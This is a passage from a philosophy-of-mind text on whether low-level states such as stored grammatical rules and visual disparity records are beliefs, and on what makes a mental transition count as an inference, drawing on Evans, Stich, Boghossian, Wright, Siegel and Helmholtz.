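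On an alternative view, the content must be used, not merely available. Jack thinks about penguins when he uses the belief to draw a conclusion or answer a question, and a functionalist can describe those events without mentioning experience. Crane would object that accessing a state just is bringing about a phenomenally conscious event with its content. He also points out that much information-processing is unconscious, so availability to another system can't be what makes a state conscious. This is true, but access consciousness requires availability for report and for reasoning in general. The record of disparity doesn't meet this requirement just by being available to the mechanism that computes depth.

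### A creature that reasons without experience

Zombies have full access without any experience, since they answer questions, make plans and revise their theories as we do. Smithies denies that there could be a *cognitive zombie*, an unconscious creature capable of cognition, because by "cognition" he means states and processes that are subject to norms of rationality. He calls a zombie's representations "z-liefs" and denies that they could give it knowledge of the world. Pitt would presumably say that a zombie lacks even dispositions to believe, since it can never consciously affirm anything. If Searle is right, a zombie has no mental states with content.

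A functionalist says the zombie has beliefs because its states do everything that ours do. Schwitzgebel, who includes conscious experiences among the things a believer is disposed to have, could say it matches most of the pattern for belief. Smithies accuses functionalists of chauvinism for refusing to count Karl's conviction as a belief merely because it has unusual effects. Functionalists can accuse him of the same, since he refuses to count states with all the usual effects merely because no feeling goes with them. Smithies would answer that norms of rationality apply to Karl and not to the zombie, but Raleigh disputes this with his example of zombie scientists.

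Someone who thinks the zombie has beliefs doesn't have to say that stored grammar is a belief too. Overgaard and Salice raise a similar worry about groups. They argue that if a group's states count as beliefs because they represent things, influence behaviour and have some inferential connections, then subdoxastic states in individual people should count too, since they may have the same features. This is a fair objection to anyone who sets the standard that low. But the zombie's state representing rain could serve any of its desires, combine with its other states and affect its answers to questions, and a stored rule of grammar does none of this. We can therefore decide whether low-level states in human beings are beliefs without first settling whether the zombie has any.

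### Applying the test to the three examples

The stored rule of grammar fails all versions of the test. Overgaard and Salice use the sentence "Many times have I told him", in which the subject follows the verb "have". A speaker can hear that it is grammatical, but if someone asks her for the general rule for when this order is allowed, nothing comes to mind. A linguist judges that the rule holds, but on Smithies's account her judgment expresses what she has learned, not what her language system stores.

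The record of disparity affects consciousness by making part of the pattern stand out from the rest. But Crane observes that many brain states change what people experience without being conscious themselves. A state reaches consciousness in the relevant sense only if the person is conscious of its content. The viewer is conscious of a nearer region but not of a displacement of five seconds of arc, so the record also fails the test.

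The record of pupil size is the hardest of the three cases. If a man is asked about the photographs, he may come to feel convinced that one woman's pupils are larger, and this conviction has the same content as the record. The pupils may also have looked larger to him all along without his noticing. Looking larger wouldn't be enough for belief, since someone can experience the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal without believing that they are. For Pitt, the man believes that the pupils are larger only while he consciously affirms it. On the access version, the unnoticed record probably fails the test, because he couldn't reason from it before the question drew his attention to the eyes.

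For Smithies, whether the record is a belief depends on whether the man's answer expresses it. Taking the photographs away before asking helps only a little to settle this. If the men whose ratings had shifted most also answered most accurately, that would be some evidence that their answers came from the record, although men who remembered the faces better might show the same pattern. Without such evidence, Smithies has no good reason to count the record as a belief, but he can't exclude it as confidently as the other two can.

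## The content test: what does the state represent, and can its owner think it?

To find out whether a person is conscious of what a low-level state represents, we have to know what it represents. We have been assuming that the record in a stereogram viewer's visual system represents displacement on her retinas. But displacement and depth usually go together, so someone could say that the record represents depth. The viewer is conscious of depth, so the record would then do much better on the phenomenal test.

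To pass the content test, a state must have a reasonably definite content, and that content must be of a kind that a belief can have. Many philosophers take the second requirement to mean that the person herself can think the content. We need to know when "represents" applies even if, as some philosophers suspect, vision scientists use it only as a technical term.

### Displacement or depth?

On a tracking theory, a state represents whatever it reliably varies with, as the needle of a fuel gauge varies with the amount of fuel. This favours displacement, because the depth that goes with a given displacement depends on how far away the viewer is looking. For small differences in depth, the relation is roughly

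depth difference ≈ disparity × (viewing distance)² ÷ distance between the eyes,

with the disparity in radians. If the viewer's eyes are 6.5 centimetres apart, a disparity of five seconds of arc corresponds to about a tenth of a millimetre of depth at half a metre, and to about nine millimetres at five metres. The record would be the same in both cases, so it tracks displacement better than it tracks depth. In Julesz's stereograms the two come apart completely, because the pictures are flat. If the record is about displacement, it is accurate when someone views a stereogram. If it is about depth, it is mistaken.

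Tracking theories have trouble with error, however. Suppose that the visual system sometimes goes into this state when the displacement is eight seconds of arc instead of five. We want to say that the state is then wrong. But the state now tracks displacements of either five or eight seconds, and if it represents whatever it tracks, it was right. A theorist can reply that a state represents only what it tracks in normal conditions. She then needs to define normal conditions without simply saying that they are the conditions in which the state is right.

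On theories that appeal to biological function, such as Ruth Millikan's, what a state represents depends on what natural selection favoured the relevant mechanisms for doing, so the state can be wrong when they fail to do it. But selection doesn't clearly settle whether a state represents displacement or depth. Our ancestors presumably benefited from judging depth correctly when they reached for branches, and they did so by measuring displacement correctly. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about frogs that snap at flies, since the success of a frog's ancestors doesn't settle whether it represents a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. Stored grammar raises a further difficulty because English is far too young for natural selection to have favoured its particular rules. Those rules would have to get their functions from whatever mechanism children use to learn a language.

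We could also look at how the visual system uses the state. To work out depth, it has to combine disparity with an estimate of viewing distance. This step makes sense if the record is about displacement, but it would be unnecessary if the record were already about depth. Use in a computation isn't enough to settle the content, since an engineer could run the same calculation in a device that had nothing to do with eyes. The calculation shows which quantity in the formula the state stands for, and tracking connects that quantity to the retinas. Together they give the record a fairly definite content, and the same combination might settle the content of a neural network's internal states.

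### Stich's comparison with belief

For Stich, a state represents that *p* if it resembles the belief that *p* closely enough for the purposes of the research project. The record of disparity resembles the belief that a dot is displaced, because displacement is among the ordinary causes of both. It also resembles the belief that the dot is nearer, because both can lead the viewer to point to the dot when asked for the nearest one. Stich can accept both descriptions, because a scientist who studies how the visual system matches the two images would have reason to choose the first, while one who wants to predict where the viewer will point might choose the second.

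The first part of the content test is therefore easy to pass. But the flexibility is awkward if we call the state a belief, because what a woman believes about some dots shouldn't depend on who is studying her.

Stich makes two claims about subdoxastic states that can seem to conflict but are compatible. He says that if such a state were a belief, we couldn't say which belief it was, because no sentence would correctly complete "S believes that ...". He also says, in his reply to Harman, that ordinary words can express the contents of these states. If a state that represents that *p* is a belief at all, it must be the belief that *p*, so the record would have to be the belief that a certain dot lies five seconds of arc further toward the nose. But the record differs so much from that belief in access and inferential connections that we are unwilling to treat them as the same state, and any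 other sentence would run into the same problem. The first claim therefore depends on the tests of access and integration and gives no separate reason to deny that the record is a belief.

Some stored rules might not even fit grammatically after "believes that". Stich notes that he is assuming a rule can be stated so that it makes sense to speak of believing it. "Adjectives of age come before adjectives of colour" meets this condition. But a speaker's language system might store something like an instruction to put age before colour, which nobody could believe because instructions aren't true or false.

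### The generality constraint

Someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is asleep can also think that Anna is asleep and that Ben is tall. Gareth Evans made this a general condition in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that *a* is *F* must be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any property *G* she has a concept of, and that *b* is *F*, for any other thing *b* she can think about. Evans reasoned that thinking about Anna is one ability and thinking of someone as tall is another. A person uses both when she thinks that Anna is tall, and she can use each in other thoughts. She doesn't have to believe that Ben is tall, or ever consider it, but she must be able to consider it.

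A vision scientist might explain a child's depth perception by saying that she has information about retinal disparity, although she can't use the concept of retinal disparity in any other thought. Drayson gives this as an apparent violation of the constraint. The child can't wonder whether cats have greater disparities than people, or regret that hers is small. Her visual system comes a little closer to meeting the constraint, since it can presumably record the same displacement for a different dot, or a different displacement for the same dot, but it can't combine displacement with anything outside this narrow subject.

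If the viewer is a vision scientist, she can think all these thoughts. But her visual system would have produced the same record if she had never studied vision, so the state doesn't draw on her ability to think them. To pass the second part of the test, then, the owner must both have the right concepts and be using them when she is in the state.

### Content without concepts

Evans didn't apply the constraint to everything that has content. He held that experience has nonconceptual content while judgment has conceptual content, a claim that *Subjectivity, Objectivity and Frames of Reference in Evans's Theory of Thought* mentions but doesn't defend. One of his reasons was that people can see many more shades of colour than they can name or classify. If he is right, a state can represent something even if its owner lacks the concepts we use to describe it, so the disparity record can fail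 the generality constraint and still have content. Drayson makes a similar point about subpersonal theories, which attribute the information to the visual system and so don't require the child to have the concept of disparity.

John McDowell replied that a person looking at a colour can think of it as "that shade", even if she has no name for it, so the experience may be conceptual. This reply doesn't extend to the disparity record, because the viewer isn't aware of the displacement and so can't pick it out as "that displacement".

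Anyone who calls the record a belief has to accept beliefs that require no concepts, whichever of two things "nonconceptual content" means. It may mean only that someone can be in the state without having the concepts we use to specify what it represents. The record could then have exactly the same content as a scientist's belief about the dot, and differ only in not requiring those concepts. Alternatively, the content itself may be of a different sort, perhaps because the visual system represents things more as a picture does than as a sentence does, and then the record couldn't share its content with an ordinary belief. A functionalist might accept beliefs that require no concepts, especially if she thinks that animals have beliefs but not concepts, but she would still need to show that the record does what beliefs do.

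Another response is that Evans's constraint is too strong. It seems to imply that someone who can think that seven is prime and that her dog is asleep can also think that seven is asleep, and it's unclear whether there is any such thought. Evans allowed for this by excluding predicates of the wrong category for the subject. *The generality of particular thought* goes further by objecting to two arguments for his constraint and defending a weaker one, which requires a thinker to be able to combine her ideas only across some reasonable range.

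Whether the disparity record meets the weaker constraint depends on what range is reasonable and whose capacities count. The visual system can combine many positions with many displacements, which might be enough if the system's capacities count. But a viewer who has never heard of disparity can't think any of these contents, so if her capacities count, the record fails whatever range we choose. Weakening the constraint is therefore more useful for crediting animals or small children with thoughts than for counting the record as one of the viewer's beliefs.

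### A language with a hundred sentences

We need a way to tell what grammar a speaker has stored before we can ask whether she can think it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains that philosophers call her supposed knowledge of grammatical rules "tacit" because she can rarely say what she knows and is largely unable to bring it to consciousness. If two sets of rules give the same results for every sentence, what could make it true that she tacitly knows one and not the other?

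Evans answered with a toy language, which Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out in detail. It has ten names and ten predicates, and every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. One theory of the language simply lists what each sentence means, in 100 axioms. Another has 21: ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for joining them. For example:

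- The name *a* denotes John.
- An object satisfies the predicate *F* if and only if it is bald.
- A sentence that joins a name to a predicate is true if and only if the object that the name denotes satisfies the predicate.

These three axioms entail that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald. In the list, the same result is a single axiom. The two theories agree about all 100 sentences, so we can't choose between them by asking a speaker what the sentences mean.

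However, we can look at how she learned the sentences and what she forgets. If she has been taught that *Fa* means that John is bald and *Gb* means that Harry is happy, and then understands *Fb* without further teaching, she seems to have separate states for the words. A speaker with an unconnected state for each sentence would have to learn *Fb* from scratch. If illness or injury destroys her state for the name *a*, she should lose the ten sentences that contain it and keep the other ninety. If she had a separate state for each of the 100 sentences, she could lose *Fa* alone.

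Evans therefore required a real state behind each disposition. To embody the 21-axiom theory, the speaker must have twenty states, one for each word. Two of these states help explain her response to any given sentence, and each state helps explain her responses to ten sentences. Evans thought a good account of her brain could settle whether she has these states. Wright replies that Evans has the order of evidence wrong, because we would use the patterns of learning and loss to decide which account of the brain to accept.

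The theory has 21 axioms, but Evans's account gives the speaker only twenty states. On his definition, a speaker tacitly knows that *a* denotes John if, whenever she hears *a* joined to a predicate she tacitly understands, she is disposed to judge that the sentence is true if and only if John has the relevant property. This already includes knowing how to join the words, so no separate state corresponds to the last axiom. Wright objects that the theory would be useless without that axiom, so Evans can't have given a satisfactory account of what the axioms imply about the speaker. He also objects that Evans explains tacit knowledge of names in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates, and vice versa.

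Martin Davies's refinement helps with the missing state. He required that wherever several derivations in the theory use the same axiom, a single causal factor in the speaker must help to explain her grasp of the corresponding sentences. The axiom about joining words appears in all 100 derivations, so a speaker who tacitly knows it must have a single factor that helps to explain her grasp of all 100 sentences. If she has no such factor, a theory with only twenty axioms, in which each predicate's axiom includes the rule for combining it with a name, would describe her better.

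How these speakers revise their understanding could help to distinguish them. Suppose the community starts joining names to predicates to deny things, so that *Fa* now means that John isn't bald. A speaker with one state for joining words might adjust her understanding of every sentence after hearing a few examples. A speaker who had built the joining into each predicate would probably have to change the predicates one at a time. Neither pattern would be conclusive, because the second speaker could also notice the change and consciously apply it to the remaining predicates.

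Wright objects more generally that we could keep the list of 100 meanings and add a claim about causes, such as that a single brain state helps the speaker understand every sentence containing *a*. This would explain the same patterns without saying that the state is about John. A defender of Evans can answer that the state's content explains why the ten beliefs it helps to produce are all about John, whereas the list only records that they are. I find nothing in the toy language that forces us to accept this answer, but it fits how we assigned content to the disparity record, by asking what the state contributes to a computation.

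Wright himself suggests an analogy with homing pigeons. To understand how a pigeon finds its way from an unfamiliar place, we might first write a program that turns what the bird can sense into a direction of flight, and then ask how its brain embodies the program. Nobody would conclude that the pigeon believes the program. A theory of meaning could work the same way for speakers, without requiring a separate state for each axiom. But Wright admits that we need an account of what "embodying" information means, and Davies's constraint seems to provide much of that account.

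### Why tacit knowledge isn't belief for Evans

Evans thought we shouldn't seriously say that a rat believes a food is poisonous just because it avoids the food after getting sick from it. As Wright retells the argument, a person who believes that something is poisonous can avoid it, keep it from her family or give it to them. She can take a little each day to build up resistance, or a large dose to kill herself. What she does depends on her other beliefs and what she wants. The rat's state leads only to avoidance, so calling it a belief adds nothing to saying that the food made the rat sick and the rat now tends to avoid it.

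Tacit knowledge of an axiom is even more limited. We can at least imagine a cleverer rat that moves the poison to a rival's feeding place. It is much harder to imagine what else a speaker could do with her tacit knowledge of how names and predicates combine, or what desire leads her to use it as she does. It only disposes her to form beliefs about what sentences mean, though she can use those beliefs for any purpose, including lying. Davies's constraint doesn't change this, because a state can be the common cause of her understanding of 100 sentences and still do nothing else.

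John Campbell objects that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, also has few uses. Wright answers that the test is whether the person's behaviour would vary with her other beliefs and desires. Someone who knows the plot could use it to pass an exam or to spoil the book for a friend, even if she never does either. Wright also argues against the suggestion that speakers might *intend* to follow the axioms instead of believing them. People who intend something can try to do it in misguided ways and change their approach when it fails, but tacit knowledge of an axiom shows no such flexibility.

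Evans's toy language shows that a state can have a fairly definite content, supported by evidence about learning and loss, without being a belief. We therefore have to return to the functional role of belief.

### Pupils, dots and rules

The content of the pupil record is the least definite of the three, because the state may record brightness instead of size. An experimenter could test this by lightening or darkening the irises while keeping the pupils the same size. If the men's judgments followed the brightness, we would have reason to say that the state had never recorded pupil size. In either case the men can think the content, since they have concepts of pupils, size and brightness. It is less clear whether the record draws on those concepts, and it probably wouldn't if small children with no concept of a pupil showed the same effect.

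The disparity record has more definite content, because what it tracks and how the visual system uses it both suggest that it represents retinal displacement. But most viewers can't think about retinal displacement, and a scientist who can isn't using that ability when her visual system measures it. The record therefore fails the second part of the test, unless some beliefs require no concepts.

For the stored rule, patterns of learning, loss and revision could show that a speaker has a state that functions as *r*, rather than just a long list of sentences she accepts. They might not show whether the state is more like a statement or an instruction. An ordinary speaker can't think the content of *r* if stating it requires syntactic concepts she has never learned. A linguist can, but she already spoke in accordance with *r* as a child, before she had any of the concepts she now uses to state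 it.

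## What makes a transition an inference?

One belief can cause another that logically follows from it without the person having inferred anything. Suppose a woman believes that it is Monday and the museum is shut. She has so often heard a recording of "It is Monday and the museum is shut" followed by "It is Monday" that the first thought now brings on the second, and she accepts it. She hasn't inferred that it is Monday, because if the recording had followed the first sentence with an unrelated claim, she would now believe that claim in the same way.

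An account of inference has to say what is missing here. It can't be validity, because her step is valid and because people also make bad inferences. Someone who reasons that the museum shuts on Mondays, that it is shut, and that it must therefore be Monday has inferred something, though he has forgotten about public holidays. An account should also explain how inferring can be something a thinker does, when an association merely happens to her. (Whether the states involved must be beliefs is a separate question.)

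One belief can cause another, even directly, without the thinker inferring the second from the first. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga in which a man sees Aline, believes that he sees her, drops his coffee in surprise, and so comes to believe that his shirt is stained. He doesn't infer the stain from seeing Aline. There the first belief causes the second only through the dropped coffee, but in Boghossian's own example the causation is direct. Whenever a certain depressive thinks that he is having fun, this directly causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world. He isn't drawing a conclusion either.

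### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian, adapting an idea from Gottlob Frege, argues that the depressive isn't inferring because he doesn't regard his own fun as evidence of suffering. According to the taking condition, someone who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. The woman with the recording doesn't meet the condition, but the man who forgot about public holidays does, because he can take his premises to support a conclusion that they don't support. The condition also makes inferring an action whose aim is to work out what follows from one's beliefs.

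Boghossian thinks the condition explains two further facts. The first is that a mathematician will be upset to learn that his premises only make his conclusion probable, while a scientist may not mind. The difference seems to lie in how each took the premises to support the conclusion. The second is that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but nobody could infer it directly from them, because no ordinary person could simply see that the axioms support it.

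Boghossian's account is about reasoning that is person-level, conscious and voluntary, though it may be quick, so it does not address low-level processes. He calls this kind of reasoning "System 1.5 and up", a reference to the contrast psychologists often draw between fast, automatic "System 1" thinking and slow, effortful "System 2" thinking. His example is someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained, and concludes that the streets are wet.

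Boghossian defends the restriction in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018). He argues that epistemologists care about inference because it establishes a person's reasons for a belief, those reasons can be good or bad, and she is responsible for how well she reasoned. Digestion can also go well or badly, but nobody is responsible for it in this way. On these grounds, Boghossian excludes the visual system, computers and probably all non-human animals. This gives epistemologists a good reason to set them aside, but a psychologist who calls a visual process an inference may not mean to hold anyone responsible for it, so the argument doesn't show that she is mistaken.

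### Why taking can't be another premise

It is natural to suppose that taking is a belief. The woman would then infer A from two beliefs:

1. A and B.
2. "A and B" supports A.

If the second belief is a premise, the taking condition requires her to take 1 and 2 together to support A. That gives her a third premise, and she must then take all three to support A. However many premises she adds, she needs another before she can draw the conclusion. Lewis Carroll described this regress in 1895.

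It doesn't help to say that the belief stays in the background and isn't a premise, because a premise is a belief on which the conclusion rests, and an account of inference was supposed to explain what that means. Boghossian also doubts that children have such beliefs. A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and concludes that his friend must be hiding somewhere else. He seems to be reasoning, even if he has no concept of one claim supporting another.

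A further regress concerns how the woman came to take "A and B" to support A. If she had to infer it, she needed an earlier taking for that inference. In 2018 Boghossian answered that the most basic takings come from intuition. On his view, it vividly seems to her that whenever premises of this form are true, so is the conclusion. An intuition doesn't need a justification, so this regress doesn't begin. But she still has to apply her general intuition to this particular case, and that looks like another inference.

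Boghossian replies with the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. He thinks the player can act on this general intention without inferring anything. Smithies disagrees in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, arguing that the player's belief that the ball is coming to his left combines with his conditional intention to produce an intention to hit a backhand now. This transition has the form of an inference, and without it we couldn't explain why the shot is rational. Boghossian can't rely on the player's lack of time to think it through unless he assumes that inference has to be conscious.

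### Following a rule

In 2012 Boghossian preferred to explain taking in terms of following rules. Suppose someone follows a policy of answering every email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. She treats the arrival of such an email as a reason to reply. Similarly, a thinker who follows a rule allowing her to move from "A and B" to A treats "A and B" as a reason to believe A.

This account explains why people can reason about subjects they barely understand. Most people who are told that a Malament-Hogarth space-time has no Cauchy surface, and that *x* is such a space-time, could conclude that *x* has no Cauchy surface, even if they have little idea what either term means. They seem to have learned a general pattern instead of a separate step for each subject. The account also explains why they may be unable to say exactly how their premises support their conclusion, since people often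 follow rules they can't state.

But following a rule seems to require inference. If my policy is to answer a certain kind of email, I reason that this email is of that kind, so I should answer it. If every inference involves following a rule, and following any rule involves an inference, nobody could ever begin to infer.

Boghossian considers two possible solutions. We could say that following a rule is just being disposed to act in accordance with it, but the woman with the recording is also disposed to move from "A and B" to A. Or we could say that a subpersonal mechanism stores the rule. He suspects that the mechanism would need an inference of its own to apply the rule. If the mechanism merely causes the right beliefs to appear, he thinks this account may describe System 1 well but leaves out the thinker's awareness of why she reaches her conclusion. He ends by treating rule-following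 as a basic notion that nobody can analyse.

If the relation between a process and a rule is left unanalysed, we have no way to find out whether a low-level process involves it. Hlobil raises another objection in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*. It would be absurd to say "A and B, therefore A, but that is a bad inference," and Hlobil argues that any account of inference should explain why this is either impossible or seriously irrational. Boghossian can say that it is irrational to follow a rule one thinks incorrect, but if rule-following is basic, he can't explain why.

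### Dropping the condition

Wright (2013) argues in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"* that moving the regress into a subsystem doesn't stop it. Suppose some subpersonal state registers that the premises support the conclusion. If its content is general, for example that any step from a conjunction to one of its parts is allowed, the system must work out that the present step is of this kind. If its content concerns only the present step, the system needs a new state for each of the endlessly many inferences it could make, and it would have to derive those states from something general. Either way, the system has to make another inference.

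A defender of the condition could say that the registering state guides the system without any further processing. Wright replies that some transition is then in good order even though nothing registers that it is, and that inference itself could equally be a transition of this kind. This seems right. Boghossian could insist that inference, unlike this guidance, always requires a taking, but he would then need to explain how the guidance differs from the woman's association.

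Wright's Simple Proposal is that a thinker infers a conclusion when she accepts it for the reason that she accepts the premises. He compares this with a woman who goes to the kitchen because she wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge. We don't need to add that she accepts a principle about acting on one's desires. If she regularly failed to do what she believed would satisfy her desires, we would stop crediting her with those desires and beliefs. Wright suggests that basic rules of logic are related to thought in the same way, so thinkers conform to them without having to represent them.

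Wright admits that bad inferences cause trouble for this comparison. Some people regularly reason that if it rained, the streets are wet; it didn't rain; so the streets are dry. Nobody has to reason like this to have thoughts about rain. To explain why it still counts as inference, he relies on the idea of accepting something for a reason, which he does not analyse.

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, distinguish taking premises to support a conclusion, which means representing that they do, from merely treating them as if they did. They accept that a thinker plausibly has to treat her premises as supporting her conclusion, but they find no good reason to think she must also represent that they do. It would be very odd to infer from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence, but this could be a basic form of irrationality that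 doesn't require you to also believe that the horoscope supports the conclusion. Similarly, it is irrational to believe something while believing there is no reason to believe it. If we explained this by saying that every belief comes with a belief about the reasons for it, everyone would need infinitely many beliefs.

Neither proposal counts low-level processes as inferences. McHugh and Way still treat inference as a personal-level phenomenon, in contrast to subpersonal information-processing. For Wright, the input states have to be the thinker's own reasons, and a displacement recorded by someone's visual system doesn't seem to be her reason for believing that one region is nearer. The oddity of rejecting one's own inference also helps to distinguish inferences from low-level processes, since a viewer of the Müller-Lyer lines can say "They look unequal, but the process that makes them look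 unequal is unreliable here" without being irrational.

### Reasons the thinker hasn't noticed

Boghossian requires that a reasoner be able to become aware of why she moves from some beliefs to others. Siegel offers counterexamples in *Inference without Reckoning*. In one, you are queuing at a post office and it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her expression and the way she handles the parcels, but you couldn't say so. In another, you suddenly find your pizza disgusting. Without knowing it, you are responding to its salt and grease, to an argument against eating meat, and to having learned that someone you dislike loves pepperoni.

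Siegel counts both as inferences because the conclusions depend epistemically on what produced them. An enemy's taste is a poor reason to think badly of a pizza, so a belief based on it is less well founded. Boghossian could reply that these are only causes of the belief, and that nobody has reasoned from them. Siegel adds that your conclusion would weaken if the greasy look turned out to be a trick of the light. That alone doesn't make it an inference, since the apparent depth in a stereogram also changes when its causes change. Her case depends on the claim that your belief is open to criticism because of what you were responding to.

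Siegel therefore sets aside supposed inferences from early visual states that cannot justify beliefs. The record of pupil size is harder to classify. If a man trusts one woman more than another because of this record, his opinion seems badly founded in much the same way as the one about the pizza. On her account, he may then have inferred his opinion, even if he could never have discovered why he held it.

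Smithies also allows unconscious inference but is stricter about the states involved. Suppose you go to bed wondering whether your friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride because of the forecast, and wake up knowing that he will. Boghossian would call this an intuition caused by your background beliefs. Smithies objects that you wouldn't *know* he will cancel if those beliefs were lucky guesses, so your conclusion depends on them for its justification as well as its existence. He adds that toddlers who say "Dada!" when the front door opens have presumably inferred who is there, although they aren't responsible for their reasoning and have no concept of support.

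The states in these examples pass Smithies's test of conscious access, even though nobody accesses them during the inference. You could recall the forecast if someone asked how you knew, and the tennis player could say where the ball went. Smithies suggests that perhaps only consciously accessible states belong to the person. If so, an inference can be unconscious and automatic, but it can't start from a subdoxastic state.

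### A feeling that the conclusion follows

Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, looks for a condition that demands more than a causal transition but less than a belief that the premises support the conclusion. He uses Michael Dummett's example of a person who understands every line of a mathematical proof but can't see why each line follows from those before it. With training, this person might write down the next line every time and still have no sense that it follows. Shea proposes that the missing element is a feeling of reliability.

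Psychologists have found such feelings in perception, memory and action. They are a form of procedural metacognition, in which a signal monitors a mental process and affects what happens next, even if the thinker lacks concepts like "reliable" or "belief". For instance, a feeling of uncertainty makes people more likely to stop and gather information. Psychologists have also found procedural metacognition in experiments with infants and some animals. Shea argues that inference plausibly involves procedural metacognition too, but the experiments he cites concern other processes.

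A feeling isn't a premise, so Carroll's regress doesn't arise, and a bad inference can feel as reliable as a good one. Shea says the feeling isn't enough to make a transition something the thinker does, and takes no position on whether every inference needs it. His proposal concerns transitions between conscious thoughts, so it doesn't cover the steps by which the visual system computes depth or, it seems, what happened while you slept before the bike ride. The feeling may explain how people notice and correct bad reasoning, but it is an uncertain guide to whether they are reasoning at all. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say in *Inferential Transitions* that an inference repeated often enough can turn into an association and still feel like an inference.

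### Sensitivity to structure

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain inference by the structure of the representations involved. A sentence has definite parts, so "brown cow" divides into "brown" and "cow" but not into "bro" and "wn cow". They think many mental representations have parts in the same way. In what they call a bare inferential transition, one such representation leads to another because their structures fit a logical rule built into the mind's architecture. The system therefore makes the transition whenever the premises occur, unless something like a memory limit or a blow to the head interferes. No state has to represent the rule, so there is no regress.

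This account makes the woman's case testable. If she infers A, she should take the same step with other conjunctions, including ones on subjects she knows little about. She should also lose her reason to believe A if she learns that the recording was a hoax. An association doesn't respond to evidence this way. To weaken it, we would have to expose her repeatedly to "A and B" without A, and to A without "A and B". Psychologists call this procedure extinction.

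In an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, participants read a sentence of the form "If *p* then *q*" for two and a half seconds. They then saw *p* for 50 milliseconds, between other images meant to keep them from noticing it. This made *q* easier to process. When they saw *q* instead, *p* became no easier to process, although the sentence had mentioned both. An ordinary association should work in both directions, so the difference is good evidence that the process was sensitive to logical form. It is weaker evidence of unconscious inference from belief to belief, because the participants read the conditional consciously and may never have believed *q*.

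Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite studies of people who endure a harsh initiation to join a group and like the group more as a result. If they merely associated the group with the initiation, we would expect them to like it less. The usual explanation is that they believe they aren't stupid and that it would be stupid to suffer for a mediocre group, and so conclude that the group is excellent. The effect disappears in people with low self-esteem, as this explanation predicts if they lack the first premise.

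On this account, an inference can be bad because something interferes with a good rule or because the rule itself is bad, since Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether the mind's own logic is good. The account can therefore explain the habitual mistake about wet streets more easily than Wright can. It doesn't explain how inferring is something the thinker does. To explain that, they add *rich* inferential transitions, which the thinker is also disposed to endorse.

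An unconscious, automatic process can count as inference on this account, but not every process that follows rules does. A mind that always moved from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet" would be following a rule about rain, not a rule of logic. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum exclude early perception for the same reason. *Non-Inferential Transitions* discusses imagery separately because pictures have no logical structure. A drawback of this restriction is that Maya may not be inferring anything when she works out a route through Brussels from her mental image, although many people would say she is.

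### How to judge a disputed transition

These accounts differ partly because they answer different questions, so it is better to ask the questions one at a time.

1. **What are the input states?** Find out what they represent, whether the person can access them, and whether they have sentence-like parts.
2. **What is the transition sensitive to?** Keep the form of the inputs and change their subject, then do the reverse. See whether evidence or repeated exposure changes the transition.
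3. **Whose transition is it?** Ask whether the person would be irrational to make it while judging it to be a bad one, and whether poor inputs would make her conclusion worse founded.
4. **How does it fail?** A mistaken conclusion may come from a false premise, a bad rule or some interference. Consider whether the person could correct it by reconsidering her reasons, or whether there is only a fault to repair.

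When a speaker hears "Many times have I told him" and believes that it is grammatical, the inputs to this process are a representation of the sentence and, according to Stich, stored rules that she can't access. The process is sensitive to structure, since she would also accept "Many times has she warned us". Whether it is sensitive to logic depends on how her language system works. If the system stores the rules as statements and deduces from them that the sentence is grammatical, it may be making bare inferential transitions. If the rules are built into its architecture, it follows rules that aren't rules of logic, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum wouldn't call this inference.

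The speaker doesn't seem to make the transition herself in either case. Like the linguist who denies *r*, she could reject one of the rules and still hear the sentence as grammatical without being irrational. If the system fails on a very long sentence because it runs out of memory, she can't fix this by reconsidering her reasons for the rule. But her move from "It sounds fine to me" to "It is grammatical English" is her own inference, even if her language system did everything before it. We can ask why she trusts her ear, and she can change her mind if she remembers that she grew up speaking an unusual dialect.

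## Perception as a test case for unconscious inference

The idea that perceivers unconsciously infer what is around them owes most of its modern influence to Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist. He thought that people sense only the effects of objects on their nerves, yet form ideas of the objects themselves. Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, quote an 1867 passage in which he compares this process to inference, because both lead from an observed effect to an idea of its cause.

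Kiefer (2017) reports in *Literal Perceptual Inference* that Helmholtz questioned whether perception delivers "conclusions" in the sense that applies to conscious reasoning. Kiefer adds that the question isn't merely verbal, since anyone who uses "inference" in an unusual sense should be able to say how it differs from the usual one.

### Judging size from distance

An object's visual angle is the share of the visual field it takes up. According to Emmert's law, how wide an object looks is proportional to its visual angle multiplied by how far away it looks.

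As an illustration, suppose that a woman has stared at a bright square and now sees an afterimage 2 degrees wide. Geometry gives the width of an object that would fill this angle at a given distance:

width = 2 × distance × tan(angle ÷ 2)

When she looks at a wall 50 cm away, the afterimage should look about 1.7 cm wide. On a wall 100 cm away it should look about 3.5 cm wide, although the affected patch of her retina is the same size as before. (Both figures assume that she sees the distances correctly.)

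An inference theorist would say that her visual system has information about the angle and the distance, knows the law, and works out the size. The same explanation covers size constancy. When a friend walks from two metres away to four, the angle he takes up roughly halves while his distance doubles, so he doesn't seem to shrink. The theory also predicts that a mistake about distance will lead to a mistake about size. This happens in the Ames room, which looks rectangular but has one far corner much further away than the other, so a person standing in the more distant corner looks tiny.

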